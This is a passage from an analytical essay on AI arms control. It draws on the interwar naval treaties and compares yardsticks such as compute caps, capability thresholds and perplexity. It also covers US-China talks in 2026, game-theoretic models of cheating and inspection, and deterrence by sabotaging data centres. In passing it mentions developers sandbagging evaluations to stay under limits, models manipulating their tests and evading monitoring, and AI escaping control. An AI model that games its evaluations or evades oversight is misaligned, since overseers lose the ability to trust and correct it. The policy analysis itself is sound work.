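The London treaty caused a political crisis in Japan. Naval officers and opposition politicians accused the government of overriding the navy's advice, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. By 1934 opponents of limitation dominated the navy, and Japan demanded the same limit on total tonnage for all three powers. America and Britain refused. They had several oceans to guard and Japan had one, so equal totals would have made Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific.

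On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Under its terms, one country's notice ended the treaty for all, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By then Japan had walked out of a second London conference. America, Britain and France stayed and signed a weaker treaty that dropped the ratios and limited only the size and guns of individual ships.

The new treaty also had release clauses. When Japan rejected a 14-inch limit on battleship guns, the limit rose to 16 inches. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan would not say. That June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, seven months earlier. War ended what remained of the system in 1939.

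### Resented terms and broken terms

Japan left the system by the treaty's own procedure and began the *Yamato* after the limits had lapsed. The move into cruisers was also legal. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, some by a tenth or more, but Japan's cheating did not bring the system down. Agreement that the terms were fair failed first, and neither a ratio nor equal totals could secure it, because the powers had different coasts to defend.

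Fairness was only part of the cause, however. The same 60 percent limit lasted for more than a decade while civilian governments in Tokyo wanted good relations and lower spending. It became intolerable after the army seized Manchuria and Japan left the League of Nations. Each party judges for itself whether a constraint is comparable, and a change of government can reverse that judgement even if the limit stays the same.

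Japan may also have misjudged its own interest. A limit of 60 percent of American strength was generous compared with what Japan could expect once American shipyards built without limits. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 percent, and by 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall to roughly 30 percent of American strength by 1944. The trailing party in AI could make the same mistake if it compares a proposed limit with the parity it wants instead of with where it would end up in an unrestricted race.

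The case is more encouraging on defection. America, Britain and Japan began no new battleships between 1923 and the end of 1936, even without inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch, and the two years' notice required for withdrawal gave the others time to respond. The escalator clauses let the remaining members adjust without abandoning the treaty. But if they suspected one outsider of exceeding the limits, all of them could exceed the limits too, and in 1938 they had to guess how large the outsider's excess was.

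### Yardsticks for AI

Nobody has an equivalent of the ton for AI. Several proposed yardsticks compete, and each would favour somebody.

**Computing power for research.** This cap would limit the chips a company may use for experiments and for training new models, but not the chips it uses to serve customers. Capping every company at the same number of chips removes the largest company's advantage. If each company may instead use a fifth of its chips, one with a million gets 200,000 for research and one with 100,000 gets 20,000, which is another form of the Washington ratio. Either version favours companies with efficient methods. The obvious way to evade the cap is to label research as customer service, since the same chips can do both.

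**Capability thresholds** limit what a model can do, whatever went into it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for that capability, an evaluator can have novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success.

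A common threshold stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, unless the leader also has the best safeguards and can continue. This kind of constraint comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but the tests are weak. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, judged that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that such commitments give them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that once a model passes every available test, evaluators know its minimum capability but not its limits. A developer could exploit this uncertainty by testing a model without the tools and prompting that bring out its best work.

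A waiting period would require a developer to wait a set time before using a new model to help build its successor, as Anthropic does with a 14-day wait. The measure is days, which makes it easy to agree on. A 14-day wait adds at most 23 percent to a 60-day development cycle and at most 8 percent to a 180-day one, so the rule slows the fastest developer most. It hardly slows a developer that relies little on AI for its research. A company could evade the rule by using an almost finished version of the model, or by describing a new model as an update to one that has already completed its wait.

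Altman and Brockman back **perplexity** as the measure for their shared limits. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text (pretraining), then train it with rewards for good outputs (reinforcement learning). Perplexity covers only pretraining. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

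OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. With loss measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

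A limit on perplexity applies to any gain in pretraining, however the developer achieves it. This is an advantage over a cap on chips, which doesn't restrict gains in efficiency. An employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

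Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
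|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss means better prediction. A rule against loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Pretraining has been advancing quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would constrain developers now in a way it would not have in 2024.

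Kaplan also argues that developers can shift the number by changing the mix of training material or the format of the test. Companies normally want to score well on benchmarks, but under a perplexity limit, a company near the limit benefits if its model looks weaker than it is. It could achieve this by choosing a less predictable test text. Each company uses its own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their levels. A common limit would need a common test, run by someone other than the company.

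His remaining objection is about what developers would do while they waited. A cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes his further point that they could use the time to find better training methods. This would repeat the cruiser problem, with effort moving to whatever the negotiators left uncapped. A company could also come out of a pause with a large advance ready to use.

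Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have outside evaluators work inside the companies. A combination is harder to game than one score, but the companies would have to agree on how much each measure counts, and each will prefer the weighting that restricts it least. Anthropic also has an interest in making its criticism, though the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 support it.

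Even with a perfect measure, it would be unclear where to set the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, observed in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

### A full treaty design

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose limiting several inputs at once. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could make it safely. The two countries would form the initial executive council, and others could join it later. Only a few members could change the rules, which as many states as possible would follow.

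The rules for training depend on how many operations a model takes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times as much training compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set it low on purpose, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be an irreversible mistake.

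Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⵵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the level of training that requires approval, but about two years to reach the level that is prohibited. A small group could therefore break the approval rule without being detected, but it would struggle to train anything in the prohibited range.

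A fixed limit on computing power becomes more permissive as better algorithms reduce how much of it a given capability needs. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that undermines monitoring, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Violators and outsiders would face export controls and sanctions, and if a project persisted, states could disrupt it.

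Under the agreement, companies could go on using existing models, which would preserve the leaders' advantage in what they have already built. But America's larger stock of chips would lose much of its value, since nobody could use it for larger training runs, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Whether the two countries' sacrifices are comparable depends on how each government expects the race to end, because China would have to accept weaker models today and America would have to give up the prospect of stronger ones.

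Scher and colleagues also chose not to destroy the chips, so as to keep the benefits of existing AI, and rely on monitoring and enforcement instead. The Washington powers scrapped their surplus battleships, so a country that left the treaty had to spend years building new ones. A state that left this agreement would still have its data centres, which would make a breakout (a rapid move from compliance to a decisive lead before others can respond) much quicker. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more.

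Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, two of whom now call for limits, earlier objected in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their scheme could serve authoritarian ends, but they consider an unrestrained race more dangerous in that respect too. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

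### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The treaty needs the consent of the United States and China, which have so far agreed to talk. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The announcement set no limit on training, chips or research.

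*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’ (2026)* reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), Trump intends to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. Xi's statement is closer to the case for restraint, but it does not commit China to any particular limit.

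A channel for incidents was easier to agree on than a limit because neither side has to give up chips or training runs. The two sides therefore have hardly any need to judge whether their constraints are comparable, and it matters little who is ahead or who signs first. The channel could still be a first step. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

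In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that superintelligence would be a focus of talks with China at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He hoped the two countries would set up a channel for notifying each other of risks and exchange standards for testing models, according to a Chinese news report, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026). A week later Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the summit's preparatory meetings, announced that the members had reached a consensus on AI (*APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*, Stan, 2026). The consensus concerned safe deployment and responsible use rather than how capable a model anyone may build.

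Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, at a summit that also included Vladimir Putin. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), a discussion hosted by the National Committee on United States–China Relations, reviews the summit. Trump and Xi had already arranged to meet again at the G20 in Florida. Of Bessent's two aims, the exchange of testing standards would help more with a future limit, because two countries cannot hold each other to a capability threshold they measure differently.

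## How one defection can end an agreement, and when it does not

Even if the United States and China agreed on a limit, a shared test and a starting date, each would still need to know what would happen if the other cheated. The argument that restraint is hard to coordinate rests partly on the premise that violations are hard to detect and can benefit the violator quickly. These two problems make each other worse. Fear of the others' response keeps a party from cheating, but if they detect a violation late, their response may come after the cheater has already benefited.

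### How long cheating can stay hidden

Two developers who play the prisoner's dilemma once will both race. If they play it every quarter with no fixed end, each can follow a grim trigger, a rule of showing restraint until it catches the other racing and then racing for good.

In the usual notation, a developer scores T = 5 (temptation) for racing alone, R = 4 (reward) for joint restraint and P = 2 (punishment) for joint racing. The discount factor δ, a number between zero and one, is the value today of a point that arrives next quarter. δ is low if a developer is impatient or thinks the contest may be over by then.

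If cheating stays hidden for L quarters, the cheat scores T in each of them and P in every quarter afterwards. An honest developer scores R throughout. Averaged over time, with later quarters counting for less, the two courses are worth:

- Honesty: R
- Cheating: (1 − δᴸ)T + δᴸP

Honesty is at least as good when

δᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these scores the right-hand side is one third.

| Quarters before the rival notices | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
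|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

If a developer sees a 25 percent chance that the contest will end each quarter, its quarterly discount factor is at most 0.75. It would keep to an agreement if its rival could detect cheating within nine months, but not if detection took a year.

Cheats do not usually know how long they have before they are caught. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) works out the condition for an agreement to hold when cheating has a fixed chance of being detected in each period. If that chance is one in four per quarter, detection takes four quarters on average, and the discount factor must be at least 0.67, compared with 0.76 when detection always takes four quarters. Surprise inspections therefore deter better than scheduled ones with the same average delay, because a cheat loses more from being punished early than it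 gains from being punished late.

Dasdan also proves that the grim trigger is as good as any other public arrangement for keeping everyone cooperating permanently, provided that the others can't lower a cheater's score below what it would get if everyone raced. Parties that want a stronger agreement therefore need faster detection or a penalty from outside the game. His proof assumes no false alarms, and under a grim trigger a single false alarm would end cooperation permanently.

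### When a breakout ends the game

The grim trigger works only if the honest developer can race in reply and drag the cheat's score down to 2. It fails if the cheat uses its hidden quarters for a breakout. Suppose the resulting decisive lead is worth W points a quarter from then on. Cheating is then worth (1 − δᴸ)T + δᴸW, which is a weighted average of T and W. If both are larger than R, the average is too, whatever the discount factor, so greater patience no longer deters cheating.

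A developer can gain by attempting a breakout that may fail. If W is 10 and failure leads back to ordinary racing, even a perfectly patient developer gains by cheating when its chance of success exceeds 25 percent.

Whether AI is such a case depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They think the first state to achieve this might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely.

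*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), offers reasons for doubt. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that no AI could give a country a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. Nobody could rehearse the attack in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach milestones close together and to be unsure how long any lead would last.

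A decisive lead is also worth less if winning it is dangerous. If a lead is worth 10 points and a catastrophe is worth zero, a patient developer has no reason to attempt a breakout once it thinks the system that secures the lead has at least a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Few governments think the risk is that high. An agreement can still fail if a government thinks its rival might have a decisive lead within reach, even if it is wrong.

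*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) shows that two states can make a deal even when one of them could rapidly acquire a decisive weapon, provided that monitoring is perfect and has no military side effects. The other state would see the attempt at once and respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing. The danger is that a state could defect in secret and gain a head start before the other responds.

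This reassurance applies to AI only if keeping the agreement doesn't slow a party's response. A country that had sent its researchers home and switched off its chips would take longer to react than one that was still racing. Keeping both ready would solve that problem, but it would also leave each side well prepared to break out of the agreement.

### Why states refuse inspections that would reassure their rivals

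Coe and Vaynman argue that even if being able to detect cheating is enough to sustain an agreement, states may not allow inspections because inspectors would learn too much. A deal has to reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating, which they call the transparency requirement, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces, which they call the security requirement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states can't reach a deal.

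In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state decides each period whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment has some chance of succeeding, and if it fails, the rival has some chance of noticing the attempt. The state keeps its promise not to arm if the benefits it would lose when caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught, outweigh the expected gain from new weapons minus their cost. A weapon that is quick to build or very powerful therefore requires closer monitoring. If spies and satellites can monitor closely enough, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, a deal depends on how much inspectors would learn beyond whether the state is arming. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

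They test the theory on three periods that together cover almost 40 percent of the world's military build-up over two centuries:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction was at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's own safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.
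- **The years between the world wars.** The naval powers could count each other's battleships without inspectors. Armies and air forces were harder, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had left.
- **The Cold War.** In talks on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. When talks resumed in 1985, American negotiators settled for intrusive inspection of a single production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

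The 40 percent figure shows that the tension was present in some very large arms races, but not that it caused them. The two rounds of missile talks are better evidence because the inspection plan changed while the countries and weapons stayed the same. But the Soviet leadership changed too. By the second round, it had concluded that its generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence, so the new plan may not fully explain the different outcome.

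### Which technologies inspectors can check

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks why this tension is worse for some weapons than for others. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how many other uses each side has for them. Because some technologies changed category over time, there are 29 cases.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
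|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right the "dead zone" because inspectors there need to see a great deal and would learn far too much. Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Of the five technologies they put in the dead zone, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, and that treaty has no inspectors.

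Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States accept inspections anyway, since a visit to a reactor reveals little about their tanks or submarines.

Vaynman and Volpe put military AI firmly in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to fail. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. They argue that checking a general-purpose AI model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms, training data and uses.

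However, a restraint regime would not need to separate military from civilian AI if it limited all large training runs. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked compliance without inspectors, but the cost to their economies might have been too high. A cap on all frontier training is a much milder version of that ban, and it makes compliance easier to check by also restricting uses that nobody objects to.

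Inspectors would still have to tell training apart from serving customers. Governments could make that easier by requiring separate buildings for each. This kind of separation helped with missiles. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used similar launch pads. By the early 1970s, only the missiles were in underground silos. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later agreements, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the separation of missiles from space rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments can make a technology easier to monitor by changing how they build it.

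### What inspectors of AI would learn

How much a developer has to reveal depends on what the agreement limits.

| What inspectors check | What it can show | What it can miss | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and stocks | How many chips a country has and where they are | Smuggled chips, and what the chips are doing | National computing strength, including military purchases |
| Power use and cooling at data centres | Whether a large site is running | Whether it is training a model or serving customers | The location of valuable targets |
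| Records of chip activity and data traffic | Whether thousands of chips are training one model | Training that a developer disguises or splits among sites | The size and timing of the next model |
| Code, training data and the model itself | What the model can do and how the developer made it | Copies and projects at other sites | Methods a rival could copy and weaknesses it could attack |

A cap on computing power mainly requires the first three kinds of check, while a capability threshold requires the fourth, which exposes the most. The choice of measure therefore affects how much the parties must reveal. As algorithms improve, a regime that begins by counting chips may eventually have to inspect developers' methods too.

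Even the location of data centres is sensitive. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal opened reactors and enrichment plants to close monitoring, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors at those bases might have identified targets for a future war.

The sensor in the missile talks suggests that an inspection can answer one question and reveal nothing else. Two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable test for dangerous capabilities, they write, because researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings well enough to convince all experts. This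 is a strong objection to inspecting what a model can do, but a weaker one to counting chips or measuring electricity, because those are physical quantities.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a facility. It would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying. The owner could wipe the system before it left, whereas a human inspector would remember what he had seen. However, both sides would have to trust the system, and each would suspect the other of having tampered with it. Human intermediaries are also hard to trust. A neutral agency can keep secrets only if nobody infiltrates it, and the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq gives China reason to worry about infiltration.

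The United States and China also differ in how open they are. Coe and Vaynman expect deals to be easier between open societies, which can learn a lot about each other without inspectors. During the Cold War, the more open United States generally favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. American AI companies publish a good deal about their models and work in a country with a free press, so the United States may again want inspections more than China does.

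### Four defections

Governments sometimes respond to cheating less harshly than a grim trigger strategy requires. In two of the following cases the agreement collapsed after a defection, and in two it survived.

| Agreement | Who defected | When the others knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 | Immediately | The United States resumed two weeks later |
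| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russia tested a banned missile from 2008, according to Washington | Washington made the accusation public in 2014 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme | Suspicion grew from 1979, and Russia admitted the programme in 1992 | They protested, negotiated and stayed in |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | Inspectors found discrepancies in 1992 | They imposed sanctions and stayed in |

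The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an unsigned moratorium on nuclear tests while they negotiated a permanent ban. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that America was free to resume. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union prepared in secret for months, announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume, and exploded a bomb two days later. It set off dozens more that autumn, including the largest in history. The United States carried out small underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a large series in the atmosphere.

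An explosion is easy to detect, but in this case the head start came from the preparation. Similarly, an AI developer could observe a pause while assembling the chips, data and methods for a very large training run. Inspectors who looked only for the run itself would notice too late.

Even this collapse was temporary. In 1963 the same three governments banned all nuclear tests except those underground, which they left out largely because they could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and Moscow would accept no more than three.

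The INF Treaty worked well at first, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, because both governments wanted to limit what the other could learn about their remaining forces. The disputed Russian missile came later. Russia denied that it broke the treaty and accused the United States of violations. Eleven years passed between the first alleged test and the American withdrawal, so the violation did not end the treaty by itself. China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned type, which gave Washington another reason to leave.

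The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union built up a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described it in detail. Members later negotiated a draft agreement on inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying that it would endanger security and trade secrets without catching cheats.

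India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that North Korea's exit from the treaty did not set off a rush by other states to build nuclear weapons, and that Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other members of the chemical weapons treaty to follow its example.

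### Why some agreements outlast a defection

The speed of detection does not explain the difference. The other parties noticed the Soviet nuclear tests at once and the moratorium collapsed, while the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade and the convention survived.

Whether the other members stood to gain by copying the defector explains the difference better. Each nuclear superpower wanted the results of more tests and held back mainly because the other did, so one defection removed the main reason for restraint. Japan's exit from the naval limits had a similar effect on its rivals. The United States, by contrast, had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. It had nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack, and a new stock of anthrax would have added little. Japan and South Korea had more reason to want a bomb after North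 Korea's test, but they could have lost trade and American protection by building one.

The leading AI developers would be tempted to copy a defection, because a more capable model earns money and may strengthen an army whether or not a rival has a similar model. If the United States or China broke a limit on frontier training, the other would have much the same reason to follow as the United States had in 1961, when it resumed nuclear testing after the Soviet Union did. Most other countries could not follow quickly, and their position is more like that of the ordinary members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement might therefore survive a defection by a small member but not one by either of its two leaders.

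Fear of the technology could change that. If a government thought a more capable model would probably escape its control, it would want to stop a rival from building one rather than build its own in response.

Four cases can't prove much, especially when they are well known because of how they ended. States mostly sign agreements they expect to be able to keep or monitor, so few of the hardest agreements have been tried. Undiscovered cheating is also missing from the record. In none of the four cases could the defector have gained a lead that its rivals could never close, which is the main fear about AI.

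An agreement's survival can also be a poor measure of its success. The Biological Weapons Convention outlived the Soviet programme but did not stop it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and that this preserves the agreements but weakens American security.

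Egel and Vaynman draw a more hopeful lesson from Soviet cheating, that one violation need not prevent further agreements. The Soviet Union broke the SALT II agreement on nuclear arms by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. Many Americans wanted to settle that dispute before signing anything else, but the two governments still negotiated the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. An agreement can also be worth keeping for the information it provides, even if one party cheats on part of it.

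### Making defection more expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. As membership grew, outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Members still cheated, but scientists could detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The violation lasted for years without destroying the agreement, partly because each tonne emitted did only limited damage.

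In the repeated game, penalties lower a cheat's score after discovery. If cheating stays hidden for four quarters and sanctions then reduce the score from 2 to 1, the discount factor needed for restraint falls from 0.76 to 0.71. If sanctions reduce the score to zero, the required discount factor falls to 0.67. Halving the detection delay to two quarters, without sanctions, lowers it to 0.58. With these scores, faster detection lowers it more than even quite heavy penalties do.

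For AI, the obvious penalty is to stop selling chips to the violator. This would hurt a country that needs new chips every year, but a country whose data centres are already full of chips might finish a dangerous training run before the shortage affected it.

Penalties can also be reversible, so that members don't have to choose between ignoring a violation and abandoning the agreement. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, the other parties could restore sanctions if Iran broke its promises, a process called "snapback", and lift them again if it returned to compliance. But this did not stop the United States, one of the enforcers, from leaving in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

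Some of the delay in responding to a violation comes after detection, while governments argue about what to do. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments have that argument in advance. They would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit, because neither government benefits from losing control of its AI.

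If detection takes two quarters and the argument takes two more, an automatic brake could halve the delay. But each side would still have to detect the signs inside the other's laboratories. Wagman notes that the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside companies would not solve this problem between rival states. She aims for monitoring that makes cheating likely enough to be detected, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance is the better choice. An automatic brake also makes false alarms more harmful, so the two sides would need a quick way to check a disputed sign and release the brake.

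### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not believe that a pause would last without the threat of force. Militaries want the hazardous capabilities that a pause is supposed to prevent, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They propose instead that states threaten to disable any rival project that aims for dominance or risks losing control of its AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

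The threatened response would escalate in steps. A government would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, and then fire missiles at them. To reduce the chance of misunderstanding, governments would tell each other in advance what they were prepared to do. They would also build large data centres far from cities and agree not to protect them by putting them underground.

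Sabotage can deter cheating when the grim trigger cannot, because it can stop a breakout that the rival is too far behind to match. In the earlier example, a patient developer gained by cheating if its chance of a decisive lead was above 25 percent. If that chance is 50 percent without sabotage, the threat of sabotage is enough to deter cheating when sabotage would work at least half the time and leave the cheater no better off than in an ordinary race.

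Sabotage still requires monitoring, since a government can't disable a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the strategy's inventors acknowledge. A government might also mistakenly attack a data centre that was only serving customers, which is just as worrying as missing a rival's project. The threat of attack might make states less willing to accept inspections, although Hendrycks and colleagues hope it would persuade them to. A country that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its data centres, and inspectors would help saboteurs find them.

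The most serious objection is that the strategy could start the war it is meant to prevent. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, warns that small attacks can grow into large wars. Covert attacks are especially hard to deter because an attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little fear of retaliation. A state that is behind in the race might even welcome an exchange of attacks, because the state in the lead has more to lose.

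Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that seeking dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war, and that sabotage is then self-defence. That may answer the moral objection, but a state under attack is unlikely to accept its attacker's account of who started the conflict.

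History is only a rough guide. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without setting off a wider war, but Iraq then pursued the bomb in a larger and more secret programme. Unlike the United States and China, Iraq could not hit back in kind.

Other analysts at RAND would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes strengthening the American AI industry so that it could withstand an attack. Such protection is hard to combine with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. A government that protects its data centres well enough to discourage an attack also weakens its rival's means of stopping a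 breakout, and the rival may strike before the protections are finished.

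## Restraint by one company or one country

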